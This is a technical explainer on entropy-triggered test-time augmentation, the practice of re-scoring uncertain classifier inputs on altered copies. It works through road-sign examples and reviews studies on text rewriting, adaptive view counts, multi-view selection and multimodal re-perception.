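# Re-scoring uncertain inputs under controlled changes: entropy-triggered test-time augmentation and classifier reliability

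## What entropy-triggered re-scoring is

Entropy-triggered re-scoring is a way of running a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into a fixed list of classes. The classifier runs only once on most inputs. When the result has high entropy, meaning that its probability is spread over several classes, the procedure makes altered copies of the input (such as a brighter or slightly cropped one), runs the same classifier on each and combines the results. Running a classifier on altered copies without changing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, is called test-time augmentation.

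Take a car's camera that photographs a speed limit sign at dusk. The numbers that follow are invented. The classifier has three classes, 30, 50 and 80, and for this photograph it returns the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The system computes the entropy of these three numbers, a measure of how evenly they share out the total, and gets 1.03. Its designer has set the threshold at 0.70, so the trigger fires. (A daylight photograph with probabilities 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.23; there the system would have answered 30 and stopped.) It then makes three altered copies and scores them:

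| View | 30 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Brighter | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| More contrast | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Slightly cropped | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The combined answer is now 50 instead of 30. If the sign does read 50, re-scoring has corrected a wrong prediction, which is a helpful flip. If it reads 30, the flip is harmful, and the table doesn't show which is the case. The entropy of the average row is 0.99, still above the threshold, so the uncertainty has hardly fallen. A cautious design would therefore defer to the driver or the next video frame, and answer by itself only when the combined scores were clearer. All this assumes that the altered copies still show the same sign, which is true after mild brightening but not after a crop that cuts off a digit.

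*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) states the loop as a rule for text classifiers. Let H(x) be the entropy of the first prediction for input x, and e the threshold. If H(x) ≥ e, the system answers with the combined prediction over all views; otherwise it answers with the most probable class from the first pass. The altered copies were rewordings by a large language model, which take far more computation than brightening a picture, and re-scoring is wasted when every copy gets the same prediction as the original. The paper describes two common ways to combine predictions, which are averaging the probabilities, as in the table, and counting each view's top class as a vote. For the road sign, both methods give 50, with a vote of three to one.

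### The scores from a single pass

A neural network classifier first produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the class probabilities. Predictive entropy is then

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k and a class with probability zero adds nothing. For the daylight photograph the three terms are 0.049, 0.105 and 0.078, which makes 0.23; the two unlikely classes supply most of it. For the dusk photograph they are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which makes 1.03. With three classes the largest possible value is ln 3, about 1.10, when each class has a probability of one third. So the dusk photograph sits at 94% of the maximum.

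An entropy threshold copied from another work may not fit, because the maximum entropy depends on the number of classes and the base of the logarithm. With a thousand classes the maximum is 6.9, so 1.03 would be a low value. Some works, including *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021), use base-2 logarithms, which give the dusk photograph an entropy of 1.49 out of 1.58.

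An even simpler measure is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the predicted class, 0.95 in daylight and 0.50 at dusk. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using this number alone as a baseline for telling right predictions from wrong ones. They also listed the average probability that networks gave to their wrong answers, to show how misleading the number is when read in isolation. A prediction with a high value is more likely to be right than one with a low value, but predictions at 0.95 are not necessarily right 95 times in 100.

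The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Under softmax, it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities, which is ln(0.95/0.03) = 3.46 for the daylight sign and ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51 for the dusk one. Entropy, maximum probability and margin usually, but not always, mark the same inputs as doubtful. For example, (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability. The second is more doubtful by entropy (1.04 against 0.69), but the first is more doubtful by margin (0 against 0.69) because its top two classes are tied.

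### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its record. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, give the usual illustration: of all predictions with a confidence of 0.7, 70% should turn out right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin Bₘ, the average confidence with the share of right answers:

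ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall into a bin with average confidence 0.95, and 54 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other 40 fall into a bin with average confidence 0.65, and 22 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on the choice of bins, and as Conde and colleagues point out, a useless classifier can get a perfect score. If 80% of the signs on a stretch of road read 50, a program that ignores the photograph and always answers "50, with confidence 0.8" has an ECE of zero. This is one reason many researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). That program has a Brier score of 0.16, while a classifier that is always right and fully confident has a score of 0.

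AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking rather than calibration. It is the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two correct predictions have confidences 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every confidence changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.75.

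Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, shows the same separation. It divides all logits by one number, T, chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged, because the largest logit remains the largest. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, add that it leaves the ranking by maximum softmax probability unchanged. The ranking claim is strictly true only for two classes. With three, a prediction of (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) ranks just below one of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) before scaling, but at T = 0.5 the first ranks well above the second, with a top probability of 0.63 against 0.50.

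### Two causes of high entropy

The dusk photograph might have a high entropy because it is a bad photograph. If the digits cover four grey pixels, a 30 and a 50 may look identical, and no amount of training would help. Gawlikowski and colleagues call this data uncertainty (other authors say aleatoric uncertainty), where the measurement has lost the information needed to identify the sign. Or the photograph might be fine, but the classifier has not learned enough. Perhaps the sign uses a typeface from a neighbouring country that any driver could read but that the training set lacked. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and better training data or a better network can reduce it.

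Both situations can produce the same probabilities, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Entropy depends only on those three numbers, so it is 1.03 in both cases. Gawlikowski and colleagues say more generally that one cannot tell from a single softmax output how much model uncertainty has affected it.

Separating the causes of high entropy requires several predictions. Suppose two networks with different weights are trained for the same two-class task. If both return (0.5, 0.5), they give the classes equal probability, which indicates that the input is ambiguous. If one returns (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), their average is also (0.5, 0.5), with the same entropy of 0.69, but all of that entropy comes from the disagreement between the networks. The usual measure of this disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.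 It is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

Re-scoring is a different test, because it varies the input and holds the weights fixed. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, probes uncertainty in the weights, while test-time augmentation checks whether a prediction is stable under changes that should not alter the answer. Gawlikowski and colleagues likewise list test-time augmentation among the methods that do not describe model uncertainty. In practice the two are harder to separate. A prediction that shifts when the picture gets slightly brighter may come from a borderline photograph or from a network that never learned to ignore brightness. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, reports earlier experimental findings that the benefit of augmentation depends on the network's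 sensitivity to the changes used and falls as the training set grows. These findings seem to point more to gaps in what the network learned than to flaws in the photographs.

Entropy can also fail to reflect model uncertainty. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain that a network trained on cats and dogs will very likely not return 50% for each class when shown a bird. The bird's features fit one class even worse than the other, so the probability goes to the better-fitting class. They also show a digit classifier that misclassifies some rotated digits with high confidence. Such errors have low entropy, so they don't trigger re-scoring.

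### From averaged crops to a measure of uncertainty

Machine learning practitioners first used altered copies of inputs as training data. Flipping, cropping and rotating the pictures in a small training set gives a network more to learn from. Practitioners then found that altered copies also helped after training. Shanmugam and colleagues note in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) that averaging the predictions over several crops of a test image prevents any single unfavourable crop from deciding the result. For some years this practice had little theory behind it. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* describes earlier work on skin lesions and lung nodules as ad hoc use that improved performance but had no detailed formulation.

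In 2018, Ayhan and Berens studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. They ran a network on 128 altered versions of each photograph, with changes to crop, size and colour, and treated the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. They measured the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half. According to *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, the AUROC rose on the remaining photographs when the most uncertain ones went to a medical expert. AUROC here measures how well the network separates diseased eyes from healthy ones, not right predictions from wrong ones. The review also credits the pair with introducing test-time augmentation itself, which is too generous because averaging predictions over crops is an older practice. Gawlikowski and colleagues suggest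 that medical imaging researchers adopted the idea because images are costly to collect and the field already relied on altered copies for training.

Test-time adaptation is a related technique with a similar name. It changes the classifier itself during use, commonly by adjusting the weights to lower the entropy of the predictions. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) argues that this works only if the network is well calibrated, so that low-entropy predictions tend to be correct. Another variant, test-time prompt tuning, begins with almost the same steps as re-scoring. *TAPS* (2025) describes making altered copies of one image, keeping the predictions with the lowest entropy, averaging them and computing the entropy of the average. The system then adjusts a learnable prompt, a set of inputs that steers the model, to lower that entropy. Re-scoring uses entropy only to decide whether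 to classify the input again, and it leaves the classifier unchanged. Both techniques are abbreviated TTA, even in the papers cited here, but a reader can tell them apart by checking whether the weights or prompts change.

### Three jobs for one procedure

People ask re-scoring to do three things: make fewer errors, report truer confidence, and flag the cases that someone else should look at.

Re-scoring reduces errors only when helpful flips outnumber harmful ones, and averaging does not guarantee this. Kimura proved that the squared error of the averaged prediction is no higher than the average squared error of the individual views, but those include the altered views. If the original view has an error of 0.10 and three altered views have 0.30 each, the theorem guarantees only an error of at most 0.25, so averaging could still do worse than leaving the input alone. A net gain can also hide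 losses. Shanmugam and colleagues criticise earlier work for reporting only the net figure even though augmentation may worsen results for many classes.

A classifier's confidence can become better calibrated without any change in its errors. Conde and colleagues built a method that limits the weight of the altered views in each prediction so that the top class, and therefore the accuracy, never changes. The method improved calibration in their tests on image classifiers. By contrast, Guo and colleagues observed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of that time had become more accurate but worse calibrated.

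Flagging depends on how well the scores rank answers by reliability, which AUROC measures. Accuracy on a test set is the share of right answers but, as Kalita and Singh stress, it does not show which ones to trust, and a triage tool in radiology has to determine that for each image. Calibration does not show this either. The program that always answers "50, with confidence 0.8" is calibrated on its stretch of road, but it gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot pick out doubtful signs.

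These differences matter most when re-scoring lowers the entropy. Suppose the three altered views of the dusk photograph had each given 30 a probability of 0.95, but the sign actually read 50. The average probability for 30 would be about 0.84, the entropy would drop below the threshold, and the car would act on a wrong answer that the first pass had flagged as uncertain.

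## Choosing which inputs to score again

To build a trigger, a designer chooses a score that measures uncertainty, a threshold for that score, and a dataset for setting the threshold. The road sign classifier used entropy with a threshold of 0.70, but that value has no special significance. It might send 5% of photographs from one camera for re-scoring and 40% from another, and the rate for a given camera can only be measured on photographs from that camera.

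With two classes, entropy, maximum softmax probability and the logit margin all rank inputs in the same order, because each depends only on the probability of the top class. With many classes, their rankings can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier has a thousand classes and re-scores any input whose entropy exceeds 0.70 nats. A prediction that gives one class 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the remaining 999 has an entropy of 1.02, so it triggers re-scoring. A prediction that splits 0.60 to 0.40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, so it doesn't, even though a few altered views could easily reverse it and would rarely reverse the first. The margin correctly ranks the second prediction as less certain. A designer still has to measure which score finds the most errors on the classifier at hand.

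A designer with labelled examples can try many entropy thresholds and keep the one that gives the best accuracy after re-scoring. Without labels, a designer can set the threshold by how many inputs the hardware can re-score. If it can re-score 15%, the threshold is the entropy that 15% of recent inputs exceed. Some designers fix a value by hand. The examples used to choose the threshold should not come from the training set, because a network is usually more certain about inputs it has trained on, and a threshold chosen on them would trigger re-scoring too often on new inputs. They should also be separate from the examples used to report the final result, because the threshold that does best on one set of data does so partly by chance, and its accuracy there tends to overstate its accuracy on new data.

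### Rewriting uncertain text

O'Brien and colleagues tested the rule given earlier, re-scoring an input if H(x) ≥ e, which they call entropy-based selective augmentation. Their three tasks were classifying text by sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), toxicity (toxic or not) and news topic. For each task they tested on familiar data, from the same source as the training examples, and on unfamiliar data. The sentiment classifiers, for instance, trained on Amazon reviews and then had to label tweets and other text. For news, the unfamiliar set was the familiar test set of 7,600 articles after a language model had restyled them as social media posts, which in principle left their topics unchanged.

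The experiments used three classifiers: BERT and T5-Large, which are language models trained on each task, and Falcon-7b, a larger general-purpose model prompted with 16 labelled examples. Another language model, Stable Beluga 2, produced four new versions of each text by one of two methods. The first was paraphrasing. In the second, in-context rewriting, the prompt also contained 16 unlabelled training texts, and the model had to rewrite the input as if it were one of them. The system then combined the predictions for the original text and its four new versions, averaging the probabilities for BERT and counting votes for T5 and Falcon.

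Before adding a trigger, O'Brien and colleagues re-scored every input. In-context rewriting raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar data by an average of 4.48 percentage points over the three tasks, and T5's by 2.66. Falcon's fell by 0.67. They rank in-context rewriting as the best method overall, but the ranking depends on how the results are combined. On the same simple average, plain paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy by 4.79 points, because it did much better than in-context rewriting on toxicity and somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

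Simpler changes helped little or not at all. One program gave each word a 30% chance of alteration, up to ten words per text. Inserting words lowered BERT's average accuracy by 0.29 points, and substituting them lowered it by 0.53. Translating the text into German and back raised accuracy by 2.85 points, but nearly all of that gain was on toxicity. A trigger can limit how many inputs are affected by harmful changes, but it cannot make those changes helpful.

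The researchers tested the trigger on BERT alone, because BERT outputs explicit class probabilities and had gained the most. These are the results on unfamiliar data with in-context rewriting:

| Task | Accuracy, first pass only | Every input re-scored | High-entropy inputs re-scored | Share re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.05% | 57.17% | 56.38% | 56.53% |
| Toxicity | 53.88% | 61.06% | 58.33% | 66.50% |
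| News | 88.57% | 89.72% | about 89.1% | 3.76% |

(The last accuracy for news is inferred from the researchers' remark that about half the gain survived.) The trigger cut the number of rewritten inputs by 57.74% on average. The average gain was roughly 3 points with the trigger on, compared with 4.48 points without it.

The trigger also worked unevenly across tasks, which the average saving doesn't show. On news, it kept half the gain while re-scoring fewer than 4% of inputs, and on sentiment it kept 85% of the gain while re-scoring 57%. On toxicity, it kept only 62% of the gain while re-scoring 67% of inputs. Re-scoring a random two thirds of the texts would be expected to do about as well, so the entropy of the first prediction seems to have carried almost no information about which toxicity texts would benefit.

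For toxicity, using Stable Beluga 2 directly as the classifier was simpler and more accurate. It got 71.76% of the unfamiliar texts right, well above BERT's accuracy with any number of Stable Beluga 2's rewrites. On sentiment and news it did worse than BERT, so the rewriting had a purpose there. Four rewrites may be more than necessary, since the gains largely levelled off after two. Even re-scoring every input recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the change of data. On sentiment, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.38% on familiar reviews to 52.05% on unfamiliar text, and re-scoring raised it to 57.17%.

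### What the threshold was tuned for

To choose the threshold, O'Brien and colleagues used labelled familiar data and no labels from the unfamiliar sets. They looked for the value that maximised a compromise between accuracy and cost:

score = (1 + β²) × a × (1 − r) / (β² × a + (1 − r)), with β = 1/500

Here a is the accuracy after re-scoring and r is the share of inputs re-scored. The formula is a version of the F-score, a standard way to combine two quantities into one, and β sets their relative weight. With β this small, r has almost no weight. At an accuracy of 0.91, for example, raising r from 10% to 90% lowers the score by about 0.00003, which is less than the gain from one more right answer in 10,000. In practice, the formula selects the most accurate threshold on familiar data and uses r only to break ties. The one exception is re-scoring every input, which makes the score zero.

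This probably explains the very different rates in the table. On familiar data, re-scoring every input raised BERT's accuracy by 2.99 points on toxicity and 0.47 on sentiment, but lowered it by 0.90 on news. A threshold tuned for accuracy on familiar news articles would therefore rarely trigger re-scoring. On the social media versions, rewriting helped BERT, but the trigger fired on only 3.76% of inputs. Setting a threshold this way assumes that re-scoring helps over the same range of entropies on new data as on familiar data, which was not true for news.

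### Adding views until the scores are clear

A system can add views one at a time and stop when the combined scores are clear, instead of deciding once whether to make a fixed set. *Adaptive Test-Time Augmentation for Low-Power CPU* (Mocerino, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, AdapTTA, for image classifiers on small processors. After scoring each view, AdapTTA averages the class probabilities from all views so far and computes the gap between the top two classes. If the gap exceeds 0.8, it returns the top class. Otherwise it scores the next view, until none are left.

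The daylight photograph of the road sign has a gap of 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92, so AdapTTA would stop after one pass. For the dusk photograph, the gap starts at 0.20, shrinks to 0.05 once the brighter copy is in the average, then rises to 0.16 and stays there for the last two views. Because the gap never reaches the threshold, AdapTTA would use all four views and return 50.

Mocerino and colleagues tested two versions of MobileNet, a compact network, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. The ten views were five crops of each photograph and their mirror images. Always using all ten raised accuracy by 3.1 points for one network and 2.9 for the other. AdapTTA achieved the same gains with an average of 4.57 and 6.26 passes per photograph, and processed between 1.49 and 2.21 times as many photographs per second. The researchers set the threshold at 0.8 in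 advance without tuning it, which makes the result more trustworthy than one obtained by picking the best of many thresholds. They suggest a lower value might have saved more time at the same accuracy.

Whether fewer passes save time depends on the hardware. On the small processor, one pass of the first network took 53 milliseconds and a batch of ten took 570. On a graphics card, which processes many images in parallel, the times were 18.2 and 18.7 milliseconds. Running an average of 4.57 passes one after another on the card would take over 80 milliseconds, more than four times as long as running all ten views at once.

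Stopping early also makes the answer depend on the order of the views. Suppose the first view gives 30 a probability of 0.84 and 50 a probability of 0.14, and the second gives them 0.96 and 0.02. The average gap is 0.82, so the system stops and outputs 30. If the three remaining views would each have given 50 a probability of 0.85 and 30 only 0.10, then 50 would have had the higher average across all five. On ImageNet such cases must have been rare or have cancelled out, because accuracy did not fall.

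### Picking a view by the predicted class

A view that helps with one class may not help with another. In *Intelligent Multi-View Test Time Augmentation*, Ozturk, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) therefore gave each class its own second view. They first ran the trained classifier on several views of every training object and recorded which view had the lowest uncertainty. The view recorded most often within a class became that class's preferred view. For a new object, the classifier scores a default view first. If the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, it also scores the preferred view for the predicted class and averages the two results.

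One weakness is that the system uses the predicted class to choose the new view, even though that class is in doubt. For example, the classifier may mistake a mug for a bowl when the handle is at the back. The system then looks up the best view for bowls. If that is the view from above, the new picture may make the mug look even more like a bowl, whereas a side view would have shown the handle. A second weakness is that the preparatory stage selects views for low uncertainty, and a prediction can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

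These views are also separate photographs or scans that were already in the datasets, rather than altered copies. They show household objects from five sides, faces at 15-degree steps, and brains in three planes. A second photograph can contain information that the first one lacks, such as the mug's handle, whereas brightening or cropping can only rearrange what the first one recorded. However, someone has to take the second photograph. The study therefore provides evidence about when to ask for another picture, but little about computed changes.

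Ozturk and colleagues report an average gain of 1.73 points over a single view, across three datasets, three networks and six measures of uncertainty. This figure is optimistic because they tried eleven thresholds on the test images and reported the best one for each combination. Since the highest threshold re-scores nothing, the best result should never fall below the single-view accuracy, even if the second views were useless. It does in three of the 54 combinations, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure. For example, the best result for one network on brain scans, with entropy as the measure, was 82.60%, compared with 84.06% for the single view. The test sets were also small. The accuracies for faces move in steps of 1.5 points, which is consistent with a test set of 66 photographs, so one network's gain of 1.5 points on that dataset is a difference of one photograph.

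One comparison in the study is more informative because it needs no tuning. With entropy as the measure, the researchers also averaged in the preferred view for every test image, regardless of uncertainty. Accuracy fell below the single-view figure in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. For the VGG-16 network on faces, it dropped from 80.30% to 74.24%. Much of the benefit of a trigger here therefore came from leaving confident predictions unchanged.

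### Second looks in multimodal models

Multimodal models, language models that also take images as input, can use the same kind of trigger when they answer multiple-choice questions about a picture. *Entropy-based Visual Re-perception Inference for Multimodal Models* describes EVRI, a method that starts with a normal answer and a written chain of reasoning. It then computes the entropy over the answer options and the margin between the top two. EVRI keeps the first answer if the margin is at least 0.9 or the entropy is at most 0.05.

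Otherwise EVRI searches the picture for more evidence. It first finds the stretch of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning where the model's choice of the next token had the highest average entropy. From that stretch and the question, the model lists the objects it should see more closely. EVRI divides the picture into ever smaller tiles, keeps those that seem relevant to the listed objects, and tests whether adding a tile raises the margin or lowers the entropy by a set amount. It inserts up to four tiles that pass this test into the reasoning just before the uncertain stretch, and the model continues from there. EVRI can repeat this process for up to three rounds in total. The model receives the enlarged tiles in addition to the original picture, so EVRI does not average separate predictions as re-scoring does.

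Despite the method's name, the entropy condition never changes which answers get a second look at the default settings. An answer with an entropy of 0.05 or less gives its top option more than 99% of the probability, so its margin is also above 0.9, whether computed from logits or probabilities. This fits the reported sensitivity tests on HR-Bench-4K, a benchmark of questions about high-resolution images, where moving the entropy threshold between 0.04 and 0.06 left accuracy at exactly 70.0%. Only a much looser threshold of 0.5 changed the accuracy, which fell to 65.5% as many doubtful answers skipped the second look.

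EVRI also checks the second answer, which replaces the first only if the margin has grown by at least 0.15 or the entropy has dropped by at least 0.05. *Entropy-based Visual Re-perception Inference for Multimodal Models* calls this a "do-no-harm" safeguard, but both conditions measure confidence, so a wrong answer can pass if the model is more confident than before. The rule still helps somewhat. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 61.5% when the researchers loosened it to almost nothing, and to 53.5% when they made it so strict that few second answers passed. They ran these tests on the same benchmark they used to measure performance, so 70.0% may be a little high, although the results barely change for settings close to the defaults.

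Re-scoring an input has to put image data through the model again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested vision-language models on 800 pairs of images and found that they mostly failed to detect when an image had changed, with accuracy falling by up to 60%. Models built to reason at length were nearly three times as vulnerable as their ordinary counterparts. A user's instruction could make a model attend to the image again, but the model's own written remarks about re-examining it could not. A trigger that only prompts a model to reflect in its generated text may therefore produce a more confident answer from the same evidence. EVRI avoids this problem because the tiles are new input.

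### Re-scoring a fixed share of inputs

All the triggers so far compare a score with a fixed threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Cross-Modal Remote Sensing Image—Text Retrieval via Evidential Learning*, instead fixed the share of inputs to re-score. Their system retrieves satellite images from written descriptions and vice versa. It ranks all test queries by uncertainty, makes four altered copies of each query in the most uncertain 10%, and returns the initial result for the rest.

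Their score is not entropy either. The network assigns each of K candidate matches an amount of evidence eⱼ, and the uncertainty is

u = K / Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1)

so it falls as the total evidence grows, wherever that evidence lies. Take three candidates with invented evidence of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. The sum is 9 and u is 0.33. Evidence of 2, 2 and 2 gives the same u, although the first case has a clear favourite and the second has none, and the entropies of the corresponding probabilities differ (0.87 against 1.10). Wang and colleagues were aware of this and added a term to the training objective that rewards high uncertainty for wrong matches and low uncertainty for right ones. Such a score is not available to someone who has to use an existing classifier as it is.

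They measured performance as the sum of six recall figures, each the percentage of queries whose correct match appears among the top 1, 5 or 10 results. On two test sets in which they had degraded half the data, re-scoring 10% of queries raised the sum from 175.46 to 178.93 and from 251.40 to 256.64, or about 0.6 and 0.9 points per recall figure. The gains were largest at 10% and slightly smaller at 15% and 20%, so here too, extending re-scoring to less doubtful inputs reduced the benefit. Alterations borrowed from ordinary photography did not consistently help.

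The setting favours the method in that the researchers used the same list of 174 word swaps to degrade the test descriptions and to alter uncertain queries. The colour changes in the two steps also have the same mathematical form. Real haze and real differences in vocabulary might match the altered copies less well.

### How many errors a trigger can reach

The trigger limits how many errors re-scoring can correct, whichever views are used. Suppose a classifier makes 600 errors on 10,000 inputs, an error rate of 6%, and the trigger selects 1,500 inputs that include 400 of those errors (these figures are invented). The trigger is useful, since 1,500 inputs chosen at random would contain only about 90 errors. But the other 200 errors have entropy too low to trigger re-scoring, so the system returns them unchanged. Even if re-scoring corrected all 400 errors it reached and introduced no new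 ones, the error rate would still be 2%.

It is hard to avoid turning any correct answers into errors, because the classifier was already right on 1,100 of the 1,500 triggered inputs. Lowering the threshold would allow re-scoring to correct more errors, but it would also put more correct answers at risk. If the trigger fired on 3,000 inputs, including 500 errors, the lowest possible error rate would be 1%. However, the additional 1,500 inputs would contain 1,400 correct answers and only 100 errors, putting 14 correct answers at risk for each error that re-scoring could fix.

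In the news results of O'Brien and colleagues, BERT misclassified 11.43% of the restyled articles, but the trigger fired on only 3.76% of the restyled articles. Even if every triggered article had been an error, rewriting could have corrected only about a third of the errors, raising accuracy to at most 92.33%.

With 8 altered views for each of the 1,500 triggered inputs, the classifier makes 12,000 passes on top of the original 10,000. That averages 2.2 passes per input, compared with 9 if the system re-scored everything. In general, with m altered views and a share r of inputs triggered, the average is 1 + m × r passes. The formula leaves out the computation needed to make the views, which is small for a crop (0.8 milliseconds on the processor that Mocerino and colleagues used, against 53 for a pass) but can far exceed that of classification when a large language model has to rewrite a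 text. If the views run one after another, a triggered photograph also takes nine times as long as an untriggered one, and a system with a deadline, like the camera in the car, has to allow for that longer time.

### When the data change

The share r in that formula depends on the data. Suppose the designer of the road sign system chose a threshold of 0.70 because 15% of a summer's photographs had higher entropy. In November there is more fog, and headlights glare on wet signs. The weights and the threshold haven't changed, but the predictions are less certain, and perhaps 40% of the photographs now have entropy above 0.70. The average number of passes per photograph rises from 2.2 to 4.2. If the car's computer could run an average of only three, it would fall behind when the photographs were hardest to read.

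The rate can also stay level or fall while errors increase. If a new sign design closely resembles one of the old classes, the classifier may give a confident wrong answer, as with the bird shown to a network for cats and dogs, and the trigger doesn't fire. The rate depends on how the entropies shift, which the classifier's accuracy on the new data does not determine.

Re-scoring a fixed share of inputs, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps the amount of computation steady, but the entropy threshold then has to change with conditions. To hold the rate at 15% in November, the system has to raise its threshold, say from 0.70 to 0.95. It then no longer re-scores a photograph with an entropy of 0.80, which it would have re-scored in July, although the photograph is just as uncertain. In a mild month the threshold falls, and the system re-scores photographs it had already classified well. A fixed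 share also requires a group of inputs to rank. Wang and colleagues had the whole test set available, whereas a camera that must classify each frame as it arrives can only compare it with earlier ones. They mention a threshold that adapts to conditions as future work.

An operator can monitor the firing rate without labels and with almost no computation. A jump from 15% to 40% is good evidence that the inputs have changed. Checking whether 0.70 is still a sensible threshold, however, requires labeling a sample of the new photographs. The sample has to include some that did not fire the trigger, because the confident errors are among them.

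## Choosing the changes, and whether they keep the right answer

Once the trigger fires, the system needs altered copies to score, so the designer has to decide which changes to make and how strong each should be. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses altered pictures to test image search. It explains that a change too weak to affect anything makes the test trivial, while a failure isn't the model's fault if the change destroyed the picture's category.

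*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) formally defines a set of changes as label-preserving if the true answer for an input remains correct after every change in the set. Blurring a photograph of a road sign doesn't change the sign itself, so the correct answer for a view here means the one careful people would give if they saw only that view. That answer can be "cannot tell".

### Lighting

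Suppose each pixel is a number x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Three formulas cover most lighting changes:

brightness: x′ = x + b

contrast: x′ = m + c(x − m), where m is the average pixel value of the picture

gamma: x′ = x^γ

The settings b, c and γ control the strength of the changes, and the picture stays the same when b = 0, c = 1 and γ = 1. A γ below 1 brightens dark areas more than light ones. With γ = 0.5, a pixel at 0.04 rises to 0.20, while one at 0.81 rises only to 0.90.

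These changes are meant to reveal a classifier that relies on the exposure of its training pictures, for instance one that has mostly seen signs in daylight. But they imitate real lighting imperfectly. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that image sensors are especially prone to noise in low light. Raising the contrast of a dusk photograph amplifies that noise along with the digits, so the result differs from what the camera would have captured at noon.

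Lighting changes can also erase detail. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so software reduces anything higher to 1. If b is 0.2, pixels at 0.85 and 0.95 both end up at 1, and a pale mark on a white background disappears.

Changing the red, green and blue values of a picture by different amounts shifts its colours. A small shift rarely matters for a speed limit sign, because people read the limit from the shapes of the digits, but it can matter for a skin lesion. If a blue-grey patch is the only feature that makes a doctor suspect cancer, a shift towards red could turn the patch an ordinary brown. A doctor who saw only the altered picture might then call the lesion harmless, even though every outline is unchanged.

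### Motion

To imitate a moving camera or object, motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of L pixels along a line:

x′(u) = (1/L) Σᵢ x(u + i·d), for i = 0 to L − 1

Here u is the pixel's position, d is a one-pixel step in the direction of motion, and the length L controls the strength. The change should expose a classifier that depends on sharp edges.

Whether a blur preserves the correct answer depends on the size of the detail that distinguishes one answer from another. An 8 differs from a 3 by the strokes that close its loops on the left. If those strokes are 2 pixels wide, an 8-pixel horizontal blur cuts their contrast to a quarter, and a sign that reads 80 may look like a 30. On a nearby sign with strokes 20 pixels wide, the same blur only softens the edges, so a designer who tested it only on nearby signs would conclude that it was safe.

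A small shift moves the whole picture by a few pixels and fills the gap at the edge. Its strength is the number of pixels moved. Kalita and Singh cite earlier work in which convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, changed their output after shifts this small. People would hardly notice such a shift, but it can remove a digit at the edge of the frame. It can also change the correct answer when the question is about position, such as which lane a car is in.

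In video, the frames just before and after the doubtful one provide another kind of view, and their distance in time controls the strength of the change. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested whether such frames show the same thing. They picked one frame from each of several thousand videos and paired it with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers checked 71,660 pairs. They accepted 81% and rejected the rest because the frames looked too different or had the wrong label, or because a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of them.

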